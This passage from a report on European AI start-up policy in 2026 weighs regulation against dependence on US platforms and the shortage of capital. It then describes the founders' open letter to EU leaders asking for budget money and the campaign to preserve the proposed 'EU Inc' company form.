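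Pärson, a partner at the venture capital firm Northzone, disagrees with the critics most openly. Writing in *Fortune* in April 2026, Pärson said that "the reflex is to blame Brussels" but that the real problem was that European founders build on infrastructure they don't own. The EIF's ranking supports this view, since 68% of fund managers put dependence on American platforms among their top three concerns and only 28% put regulation there. Atomico, using data that cover only part of the world's capacity, estimated that 75% of the computing power in large AI clusters was in the United States and 7% in Europe. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days on Washington's orders, an example of the risk of this dependence.

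Dependence can also be an advantage. The Kraków firm, with a staff of sixty, can sell a good chatbot because it rents a model it could never afford to build. If American platforms are the obstacle, one remedy is more regulation, such as the Digital Markets Act.

Surveys cannot show how much of the lag regulation causes, because the causes affect one another. An investor who avoids a recruitment start-up because of the AI Act adds to the shortage of capital, and the founder may then name capital as the barrier. Published estimates give a rough idea of scale. Atomico calculated that European pension funds would put another $210 billion into venture capital over ten years, or about $21 billion a year, if they matched American ones. The best-known estimate of how much American-backed investment Europe lost to the GDPR was $1.6 billion a year, though a later version dropped that figure. Atomico's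 number is optimistic and the GDPR one leaves out European investors, but the thirteenfold difference leaves room for a lot of error. It suggests that capital matters much more than digital regulation for start-ups in general. The balance could be different for the quarter of AI start-ups with a high-risk product.

### What founders asked for in autumn 2026

The executives who wrote to Brussels in 2023 and 2025 mainly wanted different rules or more time, but a new group that wrote to EU leaders in 2026 mainly wanted money. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) reports that 59 founders and scientists from all 27 member states published the open letter on 18 November. The signatories included the heads of ElevenLabs, Lovable and DeepL, the economist and Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, and Yann LeCun, who had signed the 2023 letter as Meta's chief AI scientist.

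The letter makes five demands:

- less red tape, and a "28th regime" that lets a company incorporate once and follow one set of rules across the EU
- more European money for growing companies, including pension and insurance savings
- a dedicated AI allocation in the EU's budget for 2028–2034
- science-led AI institutes, which the EU and its member states would fund jointly
- yearly targets for investment, computing power, talent and adoption.

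The signatories were in a hurry because the EU is now negotiating its seven-year budget, and anything left out will not be funded before 2035. They did not name a sum, which makes the letter easier to sign. It also makes it harder for finance ministers to act on, since they would have to cut other spending or pay more.

The letter's five demands still include regulation, but none is specifically about the AI Act. *'Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution', 59 tech leaders warn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories welcomed the EU's first package of simplifications but did not want it to be the last. DeepL's founder, Jarek Kutylowski, had sharply criticised the Act a year earlier, so the company's signature does not mean that it has come to like the law. The postponement had already met the most urgent demand, and an open letter about a budget will naturally ask for money.

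A day later, at the Slush start-up conference in Helsinki, another group called for more European capital, a common company form and regulatory reform. Tech.eu's *€100B in company value, one shared ambition* (2026) reports that more than 35 technology leaders, whose companies are together worth over €100 billion, backed the appeal. Butcher (2026), in *Tech founders worth €100bn tell Europe to get its sh\*t together*, puts the number of leaders at more than 40.

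The common company form is called EU Inc. It would exist alongside the 27 national kinds of company, so people also call it the 28th regime. Today, a French fund that wants to invest in the Lisbon start-up has to deal with Portuguese company law. With EU Inc, lawyers and investors would need to learn only one form. Its campaigners want founders to be able to set one up online within 48 hours, and more than 15,000 people had signed their petition by late 2025.

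The campaigners have spent the autumn defending the proposal against changes. In September, founders and investors named five provisions they thought would decide whether EU Inc was usable, according to Tech.eu's *100 days to save EU Inc* (2026). Euronews' *50 CEOs and investors urge Brussels not to dilute the EU Inc* (2026) covered a similar appeal the next day. By October, the people who devised the idea thought negotiators had gutted it, according to Tech.eu's *EU Inc* (2026), a sympathetic opinion piece. On 19 November they asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw the proposal and present it again, according to Tech.eu's *EU–INC calls on von der Leyen to withdraw and re-table EU Inc* (2026).

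Withdrawing the proposal would be risky, because a new one would go through the same governments and the same Parliament, and founders would wait longer for any result. The campaigners evidently think a weak version would be worse than a delay, perhaps because the EU rarely revisits a subject soon after legislating on it.

Founders are asking for a new EU law that would leave national governments less room to differ, even though they complain that there is already too much EU law. The request fits what they told Atomico, since fragmentation was their main complaint. But a company form alone would leave most tax and employment law, the second and fourth barriers on the list, to the member states. If the Lisbon start-up became an EU Inc, it could raise money abroad more easily, but its high-risk duties under the AI Act would still start on 2 December 2027.
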